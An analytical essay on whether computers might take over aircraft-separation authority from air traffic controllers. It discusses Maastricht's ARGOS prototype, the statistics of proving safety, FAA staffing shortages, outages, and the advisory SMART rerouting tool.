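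iFACTS helps en route controllers at Swanwick, in southern England. It predicts flight paths up to 18 minutes ahead and shows which pairs of aircraft may come too close. Controllers enter each clearance into the system, so it has the information about their intentions that an ordinary conflict alert lacks. They can also test a new heading or altitude before giving it to the pilot. iFACTS then shows the likely result, but the controller still thinks of the manoeuvre, judges it and issues the clearance.

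A remote tower replaces the view from the window with video from cameras. London City's controllers work at Swanwick, about 70 miles away, and Saarbrücken's work in Leipzig. This lets a provider move staff to another building and sometimes share them between airports, but a controller still clears each aircraft to land. LFV, a Swedish state enterprise, opened the first remote tower in 2015, so remote towers did not need private ownership either. In the United States, a trial at Leesburg, Virginia, ended in 2023 without becoming a permanent service.

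Comparisons of overall performance somewhat favour the companies. In 2005, GAO reviewed commercialised providers in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and New Zealand. It reported that safety had stayed the same or improved, and that the providers had controlled their costs and modernised their equipment. But it had little information about performance before commercialisation, so it could not tell how much of the improvement was due to the change. Accidents are also too rare for a comparison of a few countries to show which form of ownership is safer.

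Differences in size also make the comparison harder. NATS has two en route centres and DFS has four, while the FAA has 20, along with many more approach facilities and towers. A provider with two centres can test a system at one and then have only one left to equip. But the FAA can spread the cost of software over much more traffic. Joint studies by the FAA and Eurocontrol have generally found that the American system costs less per flight hour than Europe's collection of national providers.

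Despite these uncertainties, the companies' record is evidence against blaming the FAA for the division of authority between controllers and automation. NAV CANADA, NATS, DFS and Skyguide all leave ordinary separation to controllers, even where they adopted new tools earlier. Ownership may help explain how quickly a provider buys equipment, but it doesn't explain why controllers still make ordinary separation decisions.

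However, the four companies are not fully independent tests, because they follow the same international standards, buy from many of the same manufacturers and exchange traffic with their neighbours. All of them might be waiting for the same missing technology or approval. Their record is good evidence against a specifically American explanation, but it does not show whether human authority is a lasting check or a lag that every provider shares.

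### Maastricht's attempt to automate simple traffic

One of the clearest current plans to give a computer authority over separation comes from a public body, the intergovernmental organisation Eurocontrol. Its Maastricht centre, which handled 1,829,242 flights in 2025 (EUROCONTROL, 2026), is developing a system called ARGOS that would separate aircraft by itself in simple traffic.

Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* describes two ways to reach full automation. A provider can gradually automate more of the work in all traffic, as the FAA planned to do with AERA, but it must then pass through a stage in which the computer makes most of the decisions and controllers watch for mistakes. Or it can fully automate the simplest situations first and then extend automation to more complex ones. Maastricht chose the second approach to avoid the monitoring stage, which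 human-factors researchers also warn against.

ARGOS would first sort simple traffic from complex traffic. In simple traffic, it would try to send each aircraft straight to its exit point from the sector, let it climb as soon as possible and keep it high until it has to descend. It would have to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart at present, 6 miles apart one minute ahead and 8 miles apart eight minutes ahead. The extra 3 miles at eight minutes would cover an error of about 22 knots in the predicted relative speed of two aircraft.

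The computer would send clearances by data link and then check that the crew had entered them correctly. For a change of altitude, for example, it would compare the clearance with the altitude the crew had selected, which the aircraft transmits to the ground. For a change of route, it would check the planned path in the aircraft's own computer. These checks would catch many of the pilot errors that worried the National Research Council, if the aircraft had the right equipment and there was still time to correct them.

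In complex traffic, ARGOS would support the controller's decisions. Hendrickx argues that handing over routine work would leave controllers more attention for difficult problems and more time for simulator training.

The developers expected to use the existing certification process. They also applied the ALIAS project's Legal Case. Despite the expected shift in liability, they did not keep the requirement for a controller's approval in simple traffic.

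ARGOS does not appear to be separating live traffic in 2026. Hendrickx presented it as a prototype, and EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet* still calls it a "future system" that could act alone under certain conditions, such as night traffic. EUROCONTROL announced in January that the centre plans to recruit more than 100 student controllers over the coming years, so the centre does not expect to manage without controllers soon.

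If Maastricht eventually lets ARGOS clear aircraft at night, human authority over simple traffic there will have been temporary. If ARGOS meets its safety requirements but regulators, or the states whose airspace Maastricht controls, still insist that a person approve every clearance, that would be much better evidence of a lasting limit on automation than the failure of AERA. AERA never got far enough for anyone to have to decide whether to keep requiring human approval.

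## The argument that changing a very safe system is dangerous

Before Maastricht lets a computer clear aircraft at night, regulators will have to judge whether this would make flying more dangerous. Collisions between airliners are so rare that the risk could rise severalfold without anyone noticing for years. Some people conclude that providers should keep separating aircraft largely as they do now.

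### Amalberti on ultra-safe systems

René Amalberti, a French doctor and psychologist who worked for Europe's aviation regulators until 1999, described the problem in a 2001 paper, *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems*. He called a system ultra-safe if it has about one disastrous accident per 10 million operations, and gave scheduled airlines and European railways as examples.

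When accidents are common, the same failures recur and investigators can see whether a new rule prevents them. In an ultra-safe system, according to Nisula's (2018) summary of Amalberti's paper, accidents come from combinations of factors without any serious breakdown or error. They are also too rare to show which measures work. Amalberti thought safety could then become a political subject rather than a scientific one.

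People may keep adding safety measures anyway, and some of these do harm. *Five System Barriers to Achieving Ultrasafe Health Care* (Amalberti, Auroy and colleagues, 2005) reported that Europe's aviation regulators were producing over 200 new policies, rules and guidance documents a year, although the accident rate had been flat for years. Because little was known about which rules improved safety, regulators never removed the old ones. The paper also blamed several near misses and accidents on software that keeps pilots within safe limits of speed and control, because crews had misunderstood its logic. But these cases don't show that the software did more harm than good, since the accidents it prevented are much harder to count.

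Amalberti now looks too pessimistic in doubting that such systems could get much safer, a limit he called the "mythical frontier". Between February 2009 and January 2025, no accident on an American passenger airliner killed more than one person. At roughly 8 million flights a year, a rate of one disaster per 10 million flights would have meant about a dozen disasters in that time. But his point about feedback has become stronger, because for those 16 years the FAA had almost no fatal airline accidents from which to judge its safety measures.

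### From a good record to a burden of proof

The argument against giving a computer authority over separation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The present system is very safe.
2. Any large change brings failures that nobody has foreseen.
3. Nobody can show in advance that the change will make the system safer.
4. Therefore, the people who want the change must prove that it is safe.

The National Research Council came close to this argument in 1998 when it considered free flight, in which pilots would choose their own routes and perhaps keep their own distance from other aircraft. It noted that any radical change to an already safe system might make it less safe, and that accurately assessing the safety benefits might take several years of actual use.

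The argument depends much more on whether anyone can show the benefit of a large change in advance, and on how much proof regulators demand, than on the risk of the change going wrong, which few people would dispute.

### Thirty million hours

Suppose a computer causes collisions at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for N hours without one is

e^(−λN)

If N hours pass without a collision, we can be 95 per cent confident that the collision rate is below ln(20)/N, or about 3/N, per hour, because at that rate the chance of seeing no collisions in N hours is 5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million hours therefore takes about 30 million hours without a collision.

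The table converts this into years for a provider that runs the computer around the clock in one sector or in 200.

| Rate to rule out | Collision-free hours needed | One sector | 200 sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 2 months |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 17 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,700 years |

Even a good computer would probably fail this test. If its true rate were one collision in 20 million hours, twice as safe as required, it would have a 22 per cent chance of completing 30 million hours without one. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, it would have to be about 28 times as safe as the standard requires. A single collision would raise the required test time to about 47 million hours, even if the collision was bad luck.

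Engineers have the same difficulty with software on aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years on average. Finding and fixing faults during the test doesn't help enough, because the last ones appear so rarely. For six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli estimated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

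The safety of an existing system can be hard to measure too. In *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems*, Elvik and Voll (2014) examined 50 years of Norwegian railway records and found only two major accidents, one in 1975 and one in 2000. They estimated that driving a car was 5 times as dangerous as taking the train over the 20 years to 2011, but 35 times as dangerous over the last 10. Most of the difference came from the accident in 2000. Air traffic control has the same problem, so any comparison between a new computer and the present system would rely on two uncertain numbers.

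### What other evidence can add

Simulation can supply the hours quickly. Project Bluebird's simulator runs at 200 times normal speed in its simplest scenarios. At that speed, 100 computers could simulate 30 million hours in about two months. Engineers can also fill those hours with storms, radio failures and badly flown aircraft.

But a simulator tests only the problems that its designers put into it. Suppose they leave out a fault in radar data that appears once in 10,000 hours, and the computer causes a collision one time in 100 when that fault occurs. The result would be one collision per million hours, ten times the acceptable rate in the example, and no amount of simulation would reveal it.

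Near misses are much more common than collisions, so a trial can measure them sooner. If controllers lose separation once per 1,000 hours, 200 sectors will have about 100 losses in three weeks, and a trial could soon detect whether a computer halved that number. The National Research Council wanted models that could predict the likelihood of a collision from near misses and losses of separation.

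Such a model might not carry over from people to computers. If a computer halved the number of losses of separation but each was three times as likely to end in a collision, collisions would rise by half. Reports of near misses are also hard to interpret. Norwegian railway staff reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll could not determine whether railways had become more dangerous, or whether staff had become better at spotting hazards or more willing to report them. Radar recordings avoid some of this uncertainty, because software can count every loss of separation whether or not anyone reports it.

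In *shadow mode*, the computer receives live traffic data and chooses clearances but does not send them to pilots. Engineers compare its decisions with the controller's and look for dangerous ones. This tests the computer with real weather, faulty data and unpredictable pilots without putting anyone at risk.

Shadow mode can also greatly reduce the hours needed, because engineers count dangerous decisions rather than collisions. Suppose one dangerous turn in 100 would end in a collision, as in the earlier example about software assurance. A limit of one collision in 10 million hours then allows one dangerous turn in 100,000 hours. Showing that the computer meets this limit takes 300,000 hours without a dangerous turn, which 200 sectors would accumulate in two months. A provider would want at least a year of shadow mode, to include every season.

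This calculation has three weaknesses:

- The one-in-100 figure may be wrong. If the true figure is one in 10, the provider needs ten times as many hours.
- Reviewers have to recognise a dangerous turn. When the controller does something else, the traffic no longer develops as the computer planned, so only a simulation can show what would have happened next.
- Each change to the software weakens the evidence, because the hours came from an older version.

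A separate checking program, like the one in Erzberger's design, would reduce how much engineers had to prove about the main program only if the two rarely failed together. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish such independence at very high levels of reliability. Engineers would instead need an argument from the design, which can be convincing. For example, they could show that the programs use different data and methods.

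### Would it have stopped earlier improvements?

*Safety tested by humans and organisations* (Amalberti, 2023) describes a revolution in civil aviation almost every ten years for nearly sixty years. If regulators had required tens of millions of accident-free hours before each change, they could not have introduced TCAS. TCAS brought an unforeseen danger, which the Überlingen collision exposed, but regulators kept the system, clarified the rules and changed the software.

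Defenders of the argument can reply that flying was more dangerous when regulators adopted most of these improvements, so there was more to gain and the benefits showed up sooner. TCAS also left the controller's ordinary job intact. Both points are fair, but regulators have also made large changes to a system that was already very safe. In January 2005 the FAA cut the vertical separation between airliners cruising above 29,000 feet from 2,000 feet to 1,000. It could not wait for collisions to show whether this was safe, so it relied on measurements of how accurately aircraft held their altitude and on a model that converted the errors into a risk of collision.

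A computer's decisions are harder to model than an altitude error, which is a single number. But the 2005 change shows that regulators will accept indirect evidence when they understand how an accident could happen.

### The present system is changing too

The risk can change even if the controller stays in charge. If traffic grew by 2 per cent a year, it would be 40 per cent higher after 17 years, which is how long 200 sectors would take to accumulate 30 million hours. The number of pairs of aircraft that could come into conflict would roughly double. Staff shortages and equipment failures can also make the existing arrangement less safe, so its past record is an imperfect guide to how safe it will be.

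A provider could respond by limiting the number of flights. This would protect safety, but passengers and airlines would face delays and cancellations. Some travellers might drive instead, which is more dangerous. A fair comparison would therefore be between the computer and the system people would have without it in ten or twenty years.

### Small steps that can be reversed

A provider can automate its airspace gradually. Suppose it lets the computer separate aircraft in five quiet sectors for eight hours a night, or 14,600 hours a year. Even if the computer were 100 times worse than the standard of one collision in 10 million hours, the chance of a collision in the first year would be about one in seven. If the same computer ran 200 sectors around the clock, the provider could expect 17 or 18 collisions a year. A one-in-seven chance is still far too high for a deliberate experiment, so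 the provider would first need good evidence from simulation and shadow mode.

Small steps are safer but provide less evidence. A year of nights without a collision would show only that the collision rate was below about one per 4,900 hours. The trial would be useful mainly for revealing unexpected problems, such as pilots misunderstanding clearances, before they affected many flights.

Steps also become harder to reverse over time. Controllers could easily take the night sectors back after one year, but after 15 years many might never have worked them by hand, and the provider might have hired fewer people. To keep the option of going back, the provider would have to pay for extra staff and regular practice, which would use up some of the savings.

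Even with these limits, introducing automation in small steps is the best answer to the argument that the transition is risky. Small steps let a provider stop before a mistake spreads, although they don't remove the danger.

### Is slow adoption normal?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took time to spread. They expect the use of AI in safety-critical work to lag well behind its capabilities. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they attribute the delay between a new capability and its economic effects to "speed limits" such as building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation.

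Air traffic control fits this pattern, and the delay began long before modern AI. The FAA planned AERA around conventional software in the early 1980s, so distrust of machine learning can't be the only reason for slow adoption.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens accepts that safety-critical fields adopt AI slowly, but argues that gradual effects at first wouldn't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. This is a reasonable objection to predicting the future of AI from the history of electricity. It has less force for air traffic control, where a much more capable computer would still need evidence, approval and equipment on aircraft. Better AI might shorten the time needed to build and test such a system, but it could not shorten 17 years of live operation.

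### How long could this justify waiting?

If regulators required 30 million collision-free hours before letting a computer separate aircraft, they would never approve one. Shadow mode can't supply those hours, because no aircraft follows the computer's instructions. Only live operation can, and the rule would forbid it. Humans would therefore keep authority permanently, however good the computer was.

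Regulators don't apply that rule to other changes. They accept models, component tests and evidence about how developers wrote the software. By those standards, transition risk justifies a delay of roughly predictable length. With a year or two in shadow mode and then several years of limited night operation, the first use in simple traffic would be years away rather than decades. Busy airspace would take longer, because dangerous situations there are more varied and a failure would leave less time to recover.

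Amalberti expected very safe systems to be replaced eventually, so his theory doesn't support keeping the present arrangement forever. In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) argues that technical systems now have life cycles of about 30 years to a little over 100, after which something else meets the same need. His example in air transport is piloted aircraft, whose successor, drones or automated aircraft, has already appeared. The range of life cycles is too wide to predict when controllers might give up separation.

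Providers and regulators could make the delay measurable by agreeing beforehand on the number of shadow-mode hours, the acceptable rate of dangerous decisions and the conditions for ending a trial. Without such an agreement, a temporary precaution could continue indefinitely.

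## Staffing shortages, outages and the pressure to automate

The FAA has too few controllers and a good deal of unreliable equipment. Since 2025 it has also had billions of dollars to spend and leaders eager to buy new technology. If pressure could shift authority over keeping aircraft apart from controllers to computers, it would probably be happening in the United States now.

### How many controllers are missing

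In April 2026 the FAA had about 11,000 fully certified controllers and another 4,000 in training, according to its *Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*. It is about 1,600 short of its target of 12,563. It would be about 3,600 short of the previous target of 14,633, which it developed with NATCA in 2023.

Most of the reduction seems to come from a change to the FAA's staffing model. The agency lowered the factor that allows for leave, training and other time away from traffic from 2.14 to 1.87. If the target scales with this factor, the change alone would lower it from 14,633 to about 12,800. NATCA took no part in the new plan and disputes the model behind it, according to FLYING.

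Overtime fills part of the gap. The Spokesman-Review's *FAA cuts target for air traffic control staffing* reports that controllers worked 2.2 million hours of overtime in 2024, which cost $200 million. That is roughly the work of 1,100 full-time employees. The average controller worked 167 hours of overtime, about four times as much as in 2013, and many have to work six-day weeks.

The FAA is hiring quickly, but its own projections show how slowly this adds certified controllers:

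| Fiscal year | Hires | Losses | Certified at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | 2,028 | 1,460 | 10,694 |
| 2026 (plan) | 2,200 | 1,711 | 10,968 |
| 2027 (plan) | 2,300 | 1,753 | 11,134 |
| 2028 (plan) | 2,400 | 1,843 | 11,312 |

The agency plans to hire 6,900 people from 2026 to 2028 and end up with about 600 more certified controllers, which would still leave it some 1,250 below the lower target. Its 2,235 hires for 2026 slightly exceeded its plan, according to AVweb's *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*.

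### Why training takes years

Trainees start at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, where 30 to 35 per cent fail, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown wiped out hundreds of FAA controller trainees, compounding staffing woes*. The rest go to a facility and learn its routes, altitudes and procedures, then direct live traffic under supervision. Much of this knowledge applies only to that facility, so certified controllers who move have to qualify again. They make up about 1,000 of the 4,000 people in training.

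Training a controller usually takes two to three years, according to the FAA, and can take four at the most demanding facilities, according to the National Academies' *Actions From Federal Government Needed to Alleviate Air Traffic Controller Staffing Shortages*. A facility that is short of controllers also has fewer people free to teach, so a shortage tends to prolong itself. Interruptions to training make the shortage worse. The FAA lost up to 500 trainees during the 43-day government shutdown of 2025, its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told senators, according to MeriTalk.

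### Shortages that software could ease without separating aircraft

The FAA's total headcount is 3 per cent lower than in 2000, but traffic is 16 per cent lower, so the shortage is partly due to how the agency uses its staff. Controllers spent an average of 4.0 hours of each eight-hour shift directing traffic in 2025, down from 4.7 in 2008. The FAA thinks better scheduling could raise this to more than five hours, equivalent to adding about 2,700 controllers. That would more than cover the shortage, though longer spells directing traffic might also tire controllers.

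Local managers still draw up schedules by hand. The FAA bought scheduling software in 2012 but has been unable to use it properly, according to the National Academies report summarised in The Spokesman-Review. Such software would be the most useful automation for the shortage if the agency's estimate is even half right.

Canada's experience also suggests that providers can relieve a shortage without new control technology. NAV CANADA has more than 2,100 controllers and is about 170 short. Its chief executive said that delays caused by staffing and airspace bottlenecks fell 85 per cent between the summers of 2025 and 2026, according to CityNews' *Air traffic controller shortage persists* (2026). That is the company's own figure, and 2025 was a bad year to compare against. The company had rehired more than 50 retired controllers, paid extra for busy shifts and restricted leave at peak times.

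Automating separation would take much longer, and it would probably start in places where it would do little to help the busiest facilities. Maastricht's plan, like most cautious ones, begins with simple traffic in quiet airspace. The National Academies want special attention given to a small number of large, busy facilities, where overworked controllers have an outsized effect on delays.

### Newark, spring 2025

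Newark Liberty International Airport had staffing shortages and outages at the same time. In July 2024 the FAA moved the approach controllers for Newark from Long Island to Philadelphia, partly because it could not fill the positions in New York. Their radar data still came from New York over telecommunications lines.

On 28 April 2025 those lines failed. The controllers lost radar and radio contact with aircraft for up to about 90 seconds, and a backup did not take over in time. Nobody was hurt, but several controllers took trauma leave, which federal employees can take for up to 45 days. This made an already short-staffed group even smaller. The radar screens went dark again for about 90 seconds early on 9 May.

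One of Newark's runways was also closed for construction. United Airlines cut 35 round trips a day. The FAA limited the airport to 28 arrivals and 28 departures an hour during the construction, and to 34 of each afterward.

A computer separating Newark's aircraft would also have lost radar and radio. Controllers took trauma leave afterwards, which a computer would not have needed. A computer might also have kept the aircraft on paths that stayed safe for longer without instructions. But preventing another failure required better communication lines and a working backup. The FAA responded by adding fibre-optic connections between New York and Philadelphia.

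On 21 September 2026, the day the FAA launched SMART, the Philadelphia facility failed again after a circuit blew. When officials tried to switch to the backup line, they found that an Amtrak construction crew had accidentally cut it, according to NPR. The FAA paused flights in the Northeast, including at Kennedy and LaGuardia.

### What the $12.5 billion buys

In July 2025 Congress gave the FAA $12.5 billion towards what the agency calls the Brand New Air Traffic Control System. Most of it is for replacing old equipment. GAO's *Air Traffic Control Systems* (2026) describes two phases:

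- **Phase 1** covers communications, surveillance, weather and training systems, and the FAA intends to finish it by December 2028. By May 2026 it had replaced 2,560 of 5,170 old copper connections with fibre.
- **Phase 2** would include new automation to track aircraft and optimise traffic. The FAA expects it to cost about $10.2 billion, not counting buildings, and has no date for starting or finishing it.

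Replacing old equipment first makes sense, because the FAA had itself rated 105 of its 138 systems as unsustainable or potentially unsustainable, and a computer with authority over separating aircraft would need far more reliable communications than the agency has today. But this means most of the money so far is going to equipment that supports controllers, and software that might one day take over some of their decisions comes later.

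GAO also found that the FAA had no reliable estimate of the system's lifetime cost. Phase 1 had 11,389 separate project schedules and no master schedule linking them. In December 2025, Bedford wanted another $20 billion. *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) reports that a year later Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was asking for another $50.1 billion. Duffy disputed GAO's findings and promised lawmakers both documents within the week.

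### How SMART works

The FAA developed SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) under a 12-year, $875 million contract awarded in June 2026 to Air Space Intelligence, which already sold similar software to airlines. The system combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where congestion will form.

The FAA normally blocks off large rectangles of airspace around storms, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through, according to a government fact sheet described in ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026). One use of SMART, the FAA's AI system, is to show these gaps and suggest routes.

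A suggestion has to get past several people before it affects a flight. AVweb and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution describe the path:

1. FAA specialists near Washington review the system's analysis and forward a recommendation.
2. The Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, sends it on to the facilities concerned.
3. Managers at each facility decide whether to use it.
4. The airline can also decline the new route.

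Controllers then separate the aircraft as before, using STARS and ERAM. Duffy said in a briefing that SMART is not connected to either system, Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. SMART is about as advisory as a tool can be, judged by what happens if the humans do nothing.

### From Washington to the whole country

The FAA introduced SMART in the airspace around Washington and Baltimore on 21 September, added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and expanded it to all 22 centres on 10 November.

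In a letter of 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers had called for a suspension until the FAA answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight, including what the system would have to achieve in a planned 90-day evaluation. If the evaluation began with the launch, the FAA expanded the system nationwide on day 50. Its announcement didn't address the questions about testing and training. House Democrats separately asked GAO on 13 October to audit the software, partly out of concern that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information".

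A conversation with Bedford somewhat reassured Don Beyer, who had objected to the launch near his district, according to *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026). The lawmakers' questions were still reasonable, because several bad reroutes at once could send too many flights into one sector.

The published results come from organisations that want SMART to succeed. The FAA says the system helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. Delta says FAA facilities around Atlanta accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, and that 29 of its own flights took SMART's reroutes on 4 November.

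SMART's 180 reroutes in 50 days average fewer than four a day, while controllers nationwide handle up to 45,000 flights a day. At that rate SMART would save about 220 flight hours a year, far too few to justify a contract worth $73 million a year, though national use should save much more. The FAA has also not published a comparison with similar days or regions without SMART, so it is unclear how many of these flights a traffic manager would have rerouted anyway.

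Delta's figure, an acceptance rate of 86 per cent, shows that managers found most of the suggestions usable. Nobody has reported the reasons for the eight refusals, which could reflect good judgement, local habit or a shortage of staff to handle the change.

Dave Riley, a retired controller, doubts that SMART will do much about the staffing shortage, according to NPR. He is probably right in the short run. SMART can help managers keep traffic away from an understaffed sector, but a controller still has to work that sector.

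### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days after the national expansion, at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radar feeds and radio communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres. The FAA stopped departures across the country until 8:15 p.m. All of the roughly 3,500 aircraft in the air landed safely. Hindustan Times' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026) puts the final totals at more than 18,000 cancelled flights and 1.5 million affected passengers.

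Officials ruled out SMART as the cause of the ground stop the same evening. The FAA's statement, reproduced in Halldale's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, blamed the agency's old telecommunications network. Routers at two remote sites, in Arkansas and Texas, had flooded the network with about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds. Nothing published since points to SMART, and a link is implausible because SMART is not connected to the control systems.

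The part about old equipment has held up less well. The contractor that runs the network, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at the Arkansas site as part of a change from copper to fibre. These are the later explanations:

| Date | Who | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent copper-to-fibre upgrade made this worse |
| 1 December | Bedford | A technician forced through an installation on a faulty fibre line, which set off a cascade on the copper backup |
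| 2 December | Duffy | The contractor configured the new router wrongly and monitored the network poorly; the equipment was not defective |

The first account comes from CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026) and the last from Ryan. Bedford's account is less certain because it comes from *Duffy seeks stricter FAA contractor oversight*, a rewrite of news reports by the aggregator Head Topics. L3Harris had not given the government its logs by 2 December, so the cause is not settled. But all three accounts involve work to replace old equipment, even if the old network spread the damage.

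This was routine maintenance, separate from the $12.5 billion programme, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*. Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out that the contractor had completed 68 earlier installations without trouble. The overhaul involves thousands of similar jobs, which makes GAO's complaint about unlinked schedules more worrying.

The outage also shows a risk of letting computers separate aircraft. Ground computers that relied on this network would have had bad data across most of the country at once, and neighbouring centres could not have been counted on to help. Controllers coped because some radar and radio channels kept working and the FAA stopped adding aircraft. Computers might also have coped if their designers had planned for such a failure, but the designers would first need a network that one router can't disable.

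### What the pressure produced

The FAA bought a planning aid and left controllers responsible for separating aircraft, even with a staffing shortage, a fatal collision, repeated outages, new money and an administration willing to go ahead without the support of the union or critics in Congress. Duffy promised that "Humans control the airspace."

This is decent evidence that political will is not the main thing missing. It is weaker evidence that the limit would hold if someone proposed crossing it, because nobody did. SMART went from contract to first use in about three months, partly because it adapts an existing product and doesn't touch the systems controllers depend on. A program that issued clearances would have needed years of assurance work. Officials who wanted quick results would have chosen something like SMART whether they thought human authority should be permanent or last only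 until the technology was ready.

The FAA aims to have 16,425 controllers and trainees by the end of 2028, up from 14,832 in 2025. Since their careers can last 25 years or more, this plan suggests that the agency does not expect computers to take over much of the work soon.

### What a shift in authority would look like

According to ABC News, SMART is not set up to put AI in charge of flight control, at least not yet. The number of centres using SMART will not show whether that is changing.

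| Development | Who would decide? |
|---|---|
| Managers accept nearly every reroute without examining it | Managers formally, the computer in practice |
| An accepted reroute enters ERAM without retyping | Managers and controllers, as now |
| A reroute takes effect unless a manager refuses it in time | The computer, for routes |
| A computer sends a clearance that no controller has approved | The computer, for that part of separation |

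The third change could happen without attracting much attention. An engineer might present it as a way to save managers' time, and it would need no new cockpit equipment. Controllers would still be responsible for keeping aircraft separated.

The fourth would be hard to hide because it would require new rules and safety evidence. The best early sign would therefore be the specification for phase 2's automation. If it requires only better displays and predictions, the FAA will probably be buying another generation of advisory tools. If it requires the ability to send routine clearances without approval, even if that function is off at first, someone at the agency will have started planning for a transfer of authority.
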